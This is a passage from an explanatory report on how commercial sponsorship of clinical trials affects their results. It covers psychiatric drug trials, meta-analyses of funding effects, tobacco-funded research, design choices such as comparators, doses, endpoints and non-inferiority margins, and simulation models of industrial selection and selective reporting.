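| Main estimate, without trials before 1991 | 0.10 (0.00 to 0.20) | 0.32 |
| Industry-funded trials only | 0.25 (0.04 to 0.46) | 0.30 |
| Industry-funded against unsponsored trials | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27) | 0.41 |
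| Antidepressants | 0.22 (0.08 to 0.35) | 0.36 |
| Antipsychotics | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.21) | 0.31 |

The rival explanations are all partly true. The gap falls by about half, from 0.38 to 0.18, when Oostrom compares each drug only with itself. Part of the drop occurs because companies test better drugs. The rest occurs because the 0.38 figure counts placebo arms as unsponsored, and placebos usually do worse. Companies also compare their products with weaker drugs, which are on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective than the same products' comparators in other trials. But the estimate hardly changes when Oostrom also requires the comparator to be the same.

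Timing accounts for a little more of the effect. For the same pair of drugs, sponsored arms come about four years earlier than unsponsored ones, and adjusting for years since approval reduces the effect by about a fifth.

Oostrom's estimate drops to 0.10 when she gives larger trials more weight, and also when she leaves out trials from before 1991. Selective publication would affect small trials most, because they are easier to abandon quietly and more prone to flukes.

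The antipsychotic estimate does not differ significantly from zero or from the antidepressant estimate, and it comes from about a third as many trial arms, so it leaves open whether the effect extends to antipsychotics. In Drug Discovery News, Kush Dhody, president of a contract research company, warned that the findings may not apply beyond psychiatric drugs. Psychiatrists measure improvement by rating patients' behaviour, which leaves more room for influence than a blood test does. But Oostrom suggests that it is hard to predict who will respond to a psychiatric drug, which would make it harder for a company to design a trial that favours its drug.

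Nobody assigned sponsors to these trials at random, so some unmeasured difference between the trials could still be responsible. But that difference would have to make a drug do better when its own maker is involved and worse when another company is. Far fewer alternative explanations fit that pattern than fit a simple count of favourable studies.

### Trial design or selective publication

If sponsorship does cause the gap, companies must either run trials differently or publish a different selection of them. Oostrom tested the first possibility using details that trial reports usually give: the number of patients, trial length, dose, and the patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. She estimated which of these went with better results for each drug, then checked whether sponsored trials tended to have the features that suited the sponsor's drug. They barely did, and the features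 explained only 4% of the sponsorship effect.

The 95% interval for that 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so design could explain nearly half of the effect or may have worked against the sponsors. Missing data also weaken the test. The share of women was missing for 45% of arms and the dose for 23%, and Oostrom filled these gaps with averages. She had no information on how closely staff monitored patients, what other illnesses the patients had, or how willing they were to keep taking the drug.

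The evidence for selective publication is stronger. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials. Each extra standard deviation of lead raised the chance of publication by 15 percentage points among sponsored arms, compared with 3 points among unsponsored arms, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Journal editors who prefer positive results would presumably prefer them whoever paid for the trial, so this difference suggests that the companies chose which results to publish.

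How much of the effect this explains depends on how many trials are missing from the data. Adding each of the 77 unpublished trials once reduces the sponsorship effect by 20%. But Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010 and had results for only 23%, or roughly one in four. If each of the 77 represents four unpublished trials, the effect falls by about 50%. If her whole sample includes only one in four of the trials conducted, and all the missing ones resemble the 77, it falls by about 90%.

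The 90% figure deserves little confidence. In the 77 unpublished trials, sponsored drugs did about 0.18 standard deviations worse than the same drugs without sponsorship, so adding copies of those trials is bound to shrink the effect, and this scenario includes each of them 19 times. Nobody knows whether the missing trials resemble the 77. Some registered trials are also abandoned before they produce any results, which would make four too high a multiple. Oostrom calls the calculation "a back-of-the-envelope exercise". The 20% figure needs the fewest assumptions but is probably too low, because it treats the 77 as the only unpublished trials.

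If selective publication explains most of the gap, the money still causes a difference in the published literature as a whole, even if each published trial is accurate.

The sponsorship effect also shrank after leading medical journals began requiring pre-registration in 2005, which fits this explanation. It fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop. The effect was about zero in trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and 0.19 in the others, but only 12% of arms came from registered trials, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Oostrom does not attribute the whole decline to registration, because norms about openness were changing at the same time and the United States passed a law in 2007 requiring companies to report results.

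The effect was also larger for drugs with higher sales and for those among the first in their class, as expected if financial and scientific rewards drive it. The link with sales was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and the causation could be reversed, since impressive trial results help sell drugs.

### Commercial funding across medicine

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) used a broader approach and found a weaker pattern. It combined eight meta-epidemiological studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. It compared trials within meta-analyses, which removes much of the difference in what commercial and other funders choose to test.

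Across all eight studies, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06). The commercial trials showed slightly larger benefits, but chance could explain the difference. The interval includes ratios as low as 0.85, so the result does not rule out an effect of funding.

As planned in advance, the team split the studies by what they investigated. Studies of commercial funding as such gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), with no sign that it inflates benefits. Studies of whether a commercial funder was in a position to influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). The two figures differ by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.02). This may mean that commercial funding does little harm when the funder has no say in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. But there were only eight studies, and the gap could also reflect other differences between them, such as the treatments they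 covered. Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation.

A ratio of 0.88 corresponds to benefits exaggerated by 12%, but this figure can't be compared directly with Oostrom's 49% because the two are on different scales. Suppose 20% of untreated patients die, and independent trials give an odds ratio of 0.75 for death on the treatment. Then 15.8% of treated patients die, and the treatment saves 4.2 lives per 100 patients. Trials open to the funder's influence would give an odds ratio of 0.66 (0.75 × 0.88), implying that 14.2% die and the treatment saves 5.8 lives per 100. Doctors would overestimate the number of lives saved by nearly 40%.

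Oostrom's effect is still the larger of the two. Her average response rates convert to ratios of about 0.68 for antidepressants against a placebo and 0.76 for antidepressants against each other. Both ratios are crude because they use raw averages, and the first relies on only eight unsponsored arms.

A much larger analysis should make the estimate for medicine as a whole more precise. For COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), many of the same researchers persuaded colleagues to share data from 17 meta-epidemiological studies. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues report in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that seven of these studies had recorded who funded each trial but had no published analysis of it. Including them guards against publication bias in the evidence on funding, since researchers who find no funding effect may be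 less inclined to publish. After the team removed overlapping and uninformative data, 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials remained.

*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives only one COMFIT estimate, a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). It comes from the largest of the 17 datasets, which contains 19% of the trials, and the team labels it preliminary and distinct from the main analysis. The centre leading the project expected to publish the main results in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*. The final estimate could be higher or lower, and it may depend on how the team handles the 35% of trials in the database with unreported funding sources.

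### Why these estimates can all be right

Oostrom asks whether a drug does better when its own maker is involved, while Nejstgaard and colleagues ask whether benefits are larger when any company pays. The answers can differ because knowing that a funder is "commercial" isn't enough to tell whose product it wants to win.

Suppose two rival companies make equally good drugs, A and B. In independent trials, the odds ratio for death with A compared with B is 1.0. It is 0.80 in trials funded by A's maker, which favours A, and 1.25 in trials funded by B's maker, which favours B by the same amount. Averaged on the logarithmic scale that meta-analysts use, the commercial trials also give exactly 1.0. A study that only sorts trials into commercial and non-commercial would therefore find no funding effect, even though each company's trials favour its own drug, whereas Oostrom's method would find a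 large one.

This cancelling is less likely in comparisons with a placebo, because no rival sells the placebo, although a competitor may still include the drug in a trial of its own. The ratio therefore depends on the mix of comparisons in a set of meta-analyses. It also depends on how commercial funding is defined. COMFIT's commercial group includes trials with both commercial and non-commercial funding, and any of these in which the company had little influence will pull the average towards 1.

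Sponsored studies can also have a higher rate of favourable results, as the Cochrane review found, even with a ratio near 1, because whether coders count a trial as favourable often depends on statistical significance, and therefore on the trial's size. Suppose 55% of patients respond to a new drug and 45% to an old one. This difference is not significant with 100 patients in each arm, but is just significant with 200. If companies can afford larger trials, they will get favourable results more often, even when the drugs' measured benefits are identical to those in independent trials. Before Oostrom matched the arms by drug, her sponsored arms had about 15 more patients than her unsponsored ones.

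The money therefore probably causes part of the difference, at least for antidepressants. The size of that part is much less certain in other fields, and a single figure for all commercial funding may not be very informative.

### Whether "industry bias" is a useful idea

Some philosophers doubt that "industry bias" is worth measuring as a single thing. De Melo-Martín (2019), in *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences*, argues that when sponsorship damages research, it does so through mechanisms that can damage anyone's research. Academics and government-funded teams can also leave trials unpublished or report only the outcomes that worked. On this view, saying that a trial suffers from industry bias doesn't identify what is wrong with it, and once someone has found the fault, knowing who funded the trial adds nothing.

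One reply is that the funder's name helps predict a study's likely faults and whom they will benefit. Any researcher can leave a trial unpublished, but in Oostrom's data, publication depended on a drug's performance about five times as strongly when its maker was involved. Readers who know that trials were published selectively can usually tell which of two drugs the bias favors once they also know who paid for the trials.

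The known faults also don't explain the whole pattern. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored drug trials did at least as well as other trials on several standard checks of quality, yet were more favourable to the sponsor's product. A reader who relied on those checks and ignored the sponsor would miss this difference. It can be reasonable to blame sponsorship before knowing exactly how it affects results, just as epidemiologists were justified in blaming smoking for lung cancer before anyone understood how smoke damages cells.

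De Melo-Martín could accept all of this and answer that researchers should then look for the missing mechanism. Her position on remedies is the stronger one, because publishing the results of every trial corrects selective publication regardless of who paid, while disclosing the manufacturer's funding still leaves the missing trials unpublished.

Her other objection is that a single project's choice of what to study cannot be correct or incorrect in the way its findings can, so calling industry's influence on that choice "bias" obscures what is actually wrong. People do not usually call it bias when a government decides which diseases to fund research on. The weaker competitors in Oostrom's data illustrate the point, because a trial against a weak competitor can be completely accurate. De Melo-Martín does allow that a whole field can be biased if it covers its subject unevenly. A literature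 in which new drugs regularly beat weak competitors and are seldom tested against strong ones would fit that description, even if no single trial in it contained an error.

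## How the question and the study design can favour the sponsor

A sponsor can make a favourable answer likely before anyone collects data, by choosing what to ask and how to test it. Even if the researchers then measure everything accurately and report it honestly, the answer will still tend to suit the sponsor. Richard Smith, who used to run the *British Medical Journal*, says he had been an editor for nearly 25 years before he noticed that drug companies get the results they want largely by "asking the 'right' questions". Ryan Duplechin, a lawyer who represents consumers in lawsuits, quotes him in *How Drug Manufacturers Design Clinical Trials to Produce Favorable Results*.

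### Tobacco money for research on other causes of disease

In 1954, American tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had convinced their chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. The sugar industry had already set up its own research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the foundation's first scientific director moved to the tobacco committee in 1954.

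The companies said publicly that the committee would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. It had an advisory board of respected scientists, but from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. According to Bero, the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects" between 1972 and 1991. Lawyers helped to design the research as well as choose it. Law firms that acted for tobacco companies also paid for research directly, including work on genetic factors in lung disease and on how stress and low-protein diets affect health.

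A study of how stress or genes affect health can be sound, but it cannot find that smoking is harmful if it does not examine smoking. A tobacco company facing a lawsuit can cite such a study as evidence that something else made the plaintiff ill. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote that the industry had designed some special projects to find scientists who might testify for it in court or before legislators.

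The Center for Indoor Air Research, which Philip Morris and two other companies founded in 1988, did much the same for second-hand smoke. From 1989 to 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board and $4.0 million to projects reviewed by tobacco executives. Seventy per cent of the board-reviewed projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. At the National Academies workshop, Bero cited studies of carpet fumes and of whether office plants improve the air. Almost two-thirds of the executive-reviewed projects concerned second-hand smoke, but most of these measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not whether it made them ill. The industry could use low readings to argue that exposure was too slight to matter.

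A research question can be worthwhile and still suit the sponsor. In 1997 the center listed reasons to fund work on asthma and allergies that any health charity might have given, among them that asthma was becoming more common in inner cities and could be fatal. But *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* shows that Philip Morris was at the time citing research on damp homes, infections and gas cooking to argue that second-hand smoke was not to blame for children's breathing problems.

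According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a 1998 legal settlement dissolved both bodies, and a 2006 court ruling barred the American companies from re-creating them. Between those dates, Philip Morris started a research programme with a similar structure. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had worked with the old center.

The lawsuits also forced the companies to release the internal documents that much of this history is based on. Those documents are better evidence of intent than any count of published papers. But few other industries have had to release so much, so it is hard to know how typical the tobacco companies were.

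### Research agendas in other industries

Fabbri, Lai and colleagues searched all fields for studies of how sponsorship affects the choice of research topics, and found 36 (*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, 2018). Nineteen compared the topics that different sponsors paid for and showed that companies favour questions about things they can sell. Seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries to show how companies promoted topics that supported their legal and political positions. The remaining ten drew on researchers' accounts of their own experience.

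Companies pay for research on their own products, which Bero, who worked on the review, calls "self-evident" in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). It matters more whether their money draws researchers away from questions they would otherwise have studied, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the surveys and interviews, researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. But researchers' opinions about industry's proper role tended to match whether they accepted its money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that earlier researchers disagreed about whether commercial ties had skewed academic agendas much. Both sides relied on interviews, surveys and case studies, but scientists may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

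Food research provides a clearer case. In another study, Fabbri's team examined projects that food companies had paid for. About 40% concerned physical activity, compared with 10% on highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Research on exercise directs attention away from what people eat and drink. The figures cover only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by the chocolate maker Mars, because no other food companies had disclosed enough detail to analyse. Laura Schmidt, a professor of health policy, told the National Academies workshop that Coca-Cola's public list contained only about 5% of the studies it had funded, so the Coca-Cola projects may not be representative.

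Food companies also tend to fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets. A manufacturer can add a vitamin to a cereal and advertise it, but no company can market the Mediterranean diet as its own product. Schmidt pointed out that this focus also comes from the field's early work on vitamin deficiencies, where single nutrients were what mattered.

Marion Nestle, who writes about the politics of food, says in *Industry-funded research #4* (2023) that food trade associations often send her calls for proposals offering money for research "to demonstrate the benefits of our product" on one or more listed conditions. She adds that these groups won't fund proposals that are unlikely to show a benefit. This is one recipient's account, but such a call could favour the sponsor even if every applicant were honest. Suppose walnuts improve two of ten conditions and do nothing for the other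 eight. Researchers who know the field will propose the two most promising conditions, both trials will succeed, and both results will be correct. A reader who sees two successes out of two may conclude that walnuts are good for almost everything.

### Comparator and dose

A drug trial measures the difference between a drug and whatever the other patients receive. Suppose 30% of patients get better on a placebo, 50% on the best existing drug and 48% on a new one. A trial against the placebo will show the new drug ahead by 18 percentage points, and a trial against the existing drug will show it behind by 2. Both results are correct, but the new drug's maker would rather pay for the placebo trial, even though a doctor choosing between the drugs needs the other one. Duplechin says that companies avoid testing new drugs against established ones for this reason.

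A 2006 overview cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. None of these designs can show that a rival's product is better. Non-profit funders also use placebos often, though somewhat less. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, the survey of trials from 2013 to 2015, found that 62% of company-funded drug trials used a placebo (73 of 118), compared with 47% of those funded by non-profit bodies (44 of 93).

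If a company does test its drug against a rival's, it can still choose the doses. Too low a dose of the rival drug makes it look weak, and too high a dose gives its patients more side effects. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, cite a review of 42 trials that compared how well different statins lowered cholesterol. Almost all used doses that were not equivalent. Some may have reasonably used the doses that doctors usually prescribe, but those trials still cannot show which drug works better at equivalent doses.

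Doses matter particularly when two drugs are equally effective, because side effects can then determine which one the researchers favour. ProMarket describes a trial of two antidepressants, sertraline (sold as Zoloft) and venlafaxine (sold as Effexor), that sertraline's maker paid for. Both drugs worked equally well, but the researchers preferred sertraline because it had milder side effects. That comparison was unfair if the patients on venlafaxine were taking more than they needed.

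### Patients and length of follow-up

The sponsor also decides who can take part in a trial. Duplechin says that companies dislike testing new drugs on older patients, even when those patients will be the main users. Older people are more likely to have other illnesses and take other medicines, so a trial without them will usually record fewer problems than doctors later see.

Randomisation does not correct for the company's choice of entry rules, because it only decides which treatment each participant gets. It makes the comparison fair for the people in the trial but does not show whether the result applies to anyone else. Duplechin calls randomised trials "far from random" because the company sets the entry rules, which confuses choosing participants with assigning their treatments.

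The choice of sites can bias a study, just as the choice of patients can. The Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's trade association, chose the sites where researchers measured second-hand smoke for one study funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research. Even accurate instruments will record little smoke in well-ventilated rooms.

The length of a trial determines which effects it can detect. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 100 each year. In a 12-week trial with 200 patients on the drug, researchers would expect fewer than one case, and if one occurred, they couldn't tell it from chance. In a two-year trial of the same size, they would expect about four. A short trial can also miss the fact that a benefit wears off. But short trials cost less whoever funds them, so a short trial is not in itself a sign that the sponsor had something to hide.

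### Surrogate and clinical endpoints

The endpoint is what a trial measures to decide whether the treatment worked. A clinical endpoint is something that matters directly to patients, such as a stroke, death or relief from symptoms. A surrogate endpoint is a stand-in, such as cholesterol level or the size of a tumour on a scan. Surrogates respond sooner and in more patients, so a trial can be shorter and smaller. But a drug may improve the surrogate without helping patients, or may help them in one way while harming them in another.

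In their survey of trials from 2013 to 2015, Alberto and Anna Falk Delgado split the drug trials by funder, comparator and endpoint. The odds ratios in the table are for good outcomes, so a figure above 1 in the last column means company-funded trials showed larger benefits. That column and its 95% intervals come from a standard calculation on the published figures.

| Drug trials, 2013–2015 | Company-funded: odds ratio (trials) | Non-profit: odds ratio (trials) | First divided by second (95% interval) |
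|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo comparator | 2.29 (73) | 1.41 (44) | 1.62 (1.33–1.98) |
| Other comparator | 1.83 (45) | 1.37 (49) | 1.34 (0.97–1.84) |
| Clinical endpoint | 1.55 (86) | 1.29 (82) | 1.20 (1.06–1.36) |
| Surrogate endpoint | 4.10 (31) | 1.66 (11) | 2.47 (1.36–4.48) |

The gap between funders is much wider for surrogate endpoints than for clinical ones. Company-funded drug trials also used surrogates more often, in 26% of cases compared with 12%. On clinical endpoints, company-funded drug trials still showed a larger benefit, and chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. These figures do not support the survey's conclusion that funding made no difference to clinical endpoints in drug trials.

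The figure for surrogate outcomes is less reliable than it looks, because it relies on only 11 non-profit trials and the two groups of funders were testing different drugs. A drug that clears a virus from nearly every patient's blood will produce a very large odds ratio even in an unbiased trial, and companies may have had more drugs of that kind. The table shows where the gap is widest but can't establish that companies choose surrogates to widen it.

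### Non-inferiority margins

Most trials of a new drug against an old one test whether the new one is better. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether it is not much worse, which can be sensible if the new drug is cheaper, safer or easier to take. Before the trial starts, its designers set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. The trial succeeds if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any loss greater than the margin.

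Suppose 60% of 400 patients respond to the old drug and 57% of another 400 respond to the new one. The new drug is 3 points behind, with a 95% interval from 9.8 points behind to 3.8 points ahead. The trial succeeds in showing that the new drug is non-inferior if the margin is 10 points, because the whole interval is within that limit, but the same data fail if the margin is 5 points. A trial designed to show that the new drug was better would also have failed. If later companies each test their own drug against the previous one with the same 10-point margin, every trial can succeed while effectiveness falls a little each time.

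Non-inferiority margins also affect the measurement of the funding effect. Bero and colleagues counted a tie as favourable to the newer drug if the trial was reported as a non-inferiority trial. That is reasonable, because such a trial is designed to show a tie, but some of the favourable results in their count may therefore be ties.

### When each company's drug wins

Differences in trial design could explain results that would otherwise be contradictory. Bero and colleagues cite *Why olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine*, a study by Heres and colleagues of trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other. The trials' conclusions depended on which company had paid. No ranking of the three drugs can fit all three results if the trials measured the same thing in the same way, but the results are compatible if each company picked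 the doses, patients or outcomes that suited its own drug.

The team's own study, the source of Catalog of Bias's statin figures, covered 192 trials of statins against other drugs. Results did not clearly differ between the 95 industry-funded trials and the others. If anything, the odds of a result favouring the newer drug were higher in the others, by a factor of 1.49 (0.75 to 3.0). Within the industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a favourable result were 20 times as high (4.4 to 93) when the newer drug's maker had paid as when another company had, after adjusting for features such as blinding and sample size. The odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high (7.1 to 168). When researchers group all commercial funding together, the effects of rival companies can cancel out, which seems to have happened here.

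Seventy of the 192 papers did not name a funder, and companies might have left their names off papers that favoured a rival. Bero and colleagues calculated that such omissions could not easily explain the difference. It would disappear only if the rival's maker had funded nearly all of the 29 undisclosed trials with favourable conclusions, and the newer drug's maker had funded nearly all of the 45 without.

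The choice between surrogate and clinical endpoints can't explain the statin pattern either, because 189 of the 192 trials used only surrogate endpoints, regardless of who funded them. Unequal doses or selective publication could explain it, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

The pattern extends beyond statins. In UCSF's *Industry funding changes study results research shows* (2012), Andreas Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, said that industry-sponsored studies comparing two drugs directly usually favoured the sponsor's drug.

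### Why quality checklists miss these choices

Reviewers usually judge a trial with a checklist. Bero and colleagues used three items from a well-known one, each scored from 0 to 3: how patients were allocated to treatments, whether the analysis included everyone who enrolled, and blinding. Among the trials that compared two statins, the odds of favouring the newer drug were 0.28 times as high in trials with adequate blinding as in those without it.

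But all three items concern whether the trial measured its chosen comparison correctly, not whether it was the right comparison. A trial of a full dose of one statin against a weak dose of another could score 9 out of 9, and the score would be correct, since the difference between those two doses is real.

Checklists also depend on what the paper reports. Martin McKee, a professor of public health who used to edit a journal, told the National Academies workshop that it is "very naïve" to judge a study only by the methods and results on the page. A paper won't mention the design the sponsor rejected, or the pilot study that suggested which patients would respond best. The standard tools do not account for the more favourable conclusions of sponsored studies, so Adam Dunn, who studies medical evidence, infers that hidden factors contribute to them.

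That inference is reasonable, but the hidden factors could include something other than design, such as selective publication. The design features that Oostrom could observe explained little of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials. However, her estimate leaves out any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak competitor.

### Trials that regulators ask for

Drug companies have a good defence of some of these choices. The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to test their own new drugs and then reviews the results. A company seeking approval has to show that its drug works, and the most direct way is to compare it with a placebo. Regulation also helps to explain why sponsored trials do well on checklists. Bero told the National Academies workshop that methods such as blinding and randomisation usually don't differ by sponsor, largely because they are often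 regulated.

In Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*, researchers who compared trials by funder said that industry's trials also tended to come at later stages of testing than others. By then, it is more certain that a drug works, so an honest programme would have a higher success rate.

The defence works best for placebo trials before approval. It does not justify unequal doses in a comparison of two statins already on sale, and it cannot easily explain why the winner of such comparisons depends on the sponsor. It does not apply at all to the Council for Tobacco Research, since no regulator had asked cigarette makers to study stress.

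Even where the defence holds, doctors and patients lack some of the evidence they need. A regulator mainly needs to know whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell, but a doctor wants to know which of several approved drugs to prescribe. A company whose drug already sells well has little reason to pay for a trial that might show that a competitor's drug is better.

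## How sponsors select researchers and how dependence affects judgment

A company that wants a short trial with a surrogate endpoint can fund a researcher who already runs such trials, rather than persuade someone to run one. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection and argue that it can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Researchers may also judge evidence differently once they depend on a sponsor. The two effects look the same from the outside because in both cases the sponsored researchers hold views that suit the sponsor.

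### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

In 1979 the Harvard professor Bernard Lown suggested that drugs might prevent heart attacks by suppressing the irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias) that often trigger them. But he warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and thought most people with arrhythmias needed no treatment. The Harvard group judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to find out. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic about the idea and measured whether a drug suppressed the arrhythmia. That took days or weeks and cost far less.

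Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. The companies organised a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate anti-arrhythmic drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present their case. Researchers with industry funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the usual measure of success, even in studies without industry funding, such as a 1986 trial of the drug moricizine.

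According to Holman and Bruner, Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry, so money had not changed his views. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a randomised trial that counted deaths, found that the heart-rhythm drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Some of the trial's leaders had industry funding themselves. The investigators then tested moricizine in a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped that trial early, partly because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

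### A model of industrial selection

Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check whether selection alone could have this effect. In it, 20 researchers choose between giving patients a drug and leaving them untreated. Patients do better untreated, with a success rate of 50% against 45% on the drug. But researchers define success differently, so each has a personal success rate for each option, drawn at random from a bell curve around the true rate. A researcher who counts suppressed arrhythmias as successes might record a 52% success rate for the drug.

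The model then repeats these steps:

1. Each researcher gives patients whichever option he or she believes is better. The number of patients per round is the researcher's productivity, which starts between 50 and 100.
2. Researchers update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The sponsor looks for researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points, and pays for them to treat more patients.
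4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. A newcomer takes the empty place and copies the methods of one of the others, and the more productive a colleague is, the more likely the newcomer is to copy that colleague.

In the last step, a newcomer copies one of the remaining researchers, and the chance of copying each one equals that researcher's share of the group's total productivity. Suppose 19 researchers remain, each treating 75 patients, and four of them use methods that suit the sponsor. The newcomer has a 21% chance of learning from one of those four. If the sponsor pays for each of the four to treat another 100 patients, the chance rises to 38%. A newcomer who learns from one of them also qualifies for the sponsor's money, which makes the next newcomer more likely to learn the same methods.

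The more money the sponsor spent in the simulations, the less often the researchers settled on leaving patients untreated. Nobody in the model lies, and the money never affects what anyone believes about their data. Industry scientists sometimes say that distrusting them is irrational because they trained at the same universities as everyone else. In this model they would be right about their integrity, but the sponsor's spending would still lead their field to the wrong answer more often.

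The sponsor has no effect if all the researchers use the same methods, because it has no basis for choosing among them. But variety in methods made the researchers less accurate even without a sponsor, since newcomers sometimes happened to learn from people whose methods made the drug look better than it was. The sponsor's money therefore worsens an existing problem.

Public money can make it worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model. It funds any researcher who treats more than 75 patients per round. A researcher who treats 60 patients qualifies if the sponsor pays for 20 more, but an equally able colleague without the sponsor's money does not. The agency rewards merit, but it gives a disproportionate share of its money to people the sponsor had already chosen. The researchers became more accurate when the agency ignored work that the sponsor had paid for. Many of the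 industry-funded researchers in the arrhythmia case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

The model leaves out some ways in which real fields correct themselves. Its researchers count a colleague's success the same however the colleague measured it, so they find evidence that a drug suppresses arrhythmia as persuasive as evidence that it saves lives. Lown's group did not treat the two as equivalent. Researchers in the model also keep the same methods for their whole careers, whereas Winkle changed his, and none of them can run one large trial of the outcome that matters most. The arrhythmia case shows that such a trial can overturn a consensus, although this one came ten years after Lown's warning. The case is not an independent test of the model, because Holman and Bruner designed the model with that case in mind.

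A sponsor can also choose researchers for their subject instead of their methods. The tobacco industry paid for research on stress and genes, and it supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer.

### Passing on only the convenient studies

Sponsors can benefit from research they didn't pay for. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a sponsor that leaves scientists alone and tries only to mislead policymakers about the scientists' findings.

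In their model, scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is better. In one version the new treatment works 60% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Policymakers start out sceptical of it. They do no research themselves, but hear from some of the scientists and from the sponsor, which wants them to keep believing the new treatment is worse. The sponsor reads every study and passes on only those in which the new treatment worked less than half the time. These studies are genuine, and the scientists have published all their results.

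In many simulations the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. The sponsor succeeded most easily when studies were small. If the true success rate is 60%, fewer than half the patients will have a success by chance in about 17% of 10-patient studies, but in less than 2% of 100-patient studies. The table shows the effect of study size for scientists who can treat 1,000 patients in total.

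| | Studies of 10 patients | Studies of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that a study shows fewer than half successes | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Expected number of misleading studies | 16.6 | 0.17 |

The same budget yields about 100 times as many misleading studies when the scientists spend it on many small studies instead of a few large ones. If they run ten large studies, the sponsor has only about a 16% chance of finding at least one it can use. If they run 100 small ones, it can expect to find about 17, in which the treatment worked for about 36% of patients on average. Someone who read only those 17 studies would have good reason to think the treatment was worse than the old one.

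The same arithmetic applies to a second strategy that Weatherall and colleagues modelled, in which the sponsor runs its own studies and publishes only the ones it likes. For a fixed budget, the sponsor always did best by running the smallest studies it could. At the extreme, with 1,000 studies of one patient each, it could publish about 400 failures and no successes without inventing any data.

Whether policymakers end up right depends largely on how many scientists they hear from directly. Someone deciding between success rates of 60% and 40% needs only to compare the total successes with the total failures. If the true rate is 60%, an average study of 10 patients has two more successes than failures, while an average misleading study has about 2.8 more failures than successes. If 20 scientists each run a study, the sponsor can expect to find 3.3 misleading ones, with 9.4 more failures than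 successes between them. Hearing directly from four scientists adds 8 extra successes on average, which is too few to outweigh the sponsor's studies, while hearing from five adds 10, which is just enough.

More studies do not necessarily help. With 40 scientists instead of 20, the sponsor has twice as many misleading studies to pass on, and the policymaker would have to hear from ten scientists to learn the truth. Larger studies help much more. If each of the 20 scientists treated 100 patients, hearing from one of them would usually be enough.

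Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the sponsor's effect. In another variant of the model, policymakers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one study for each side. They still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported all the studies.

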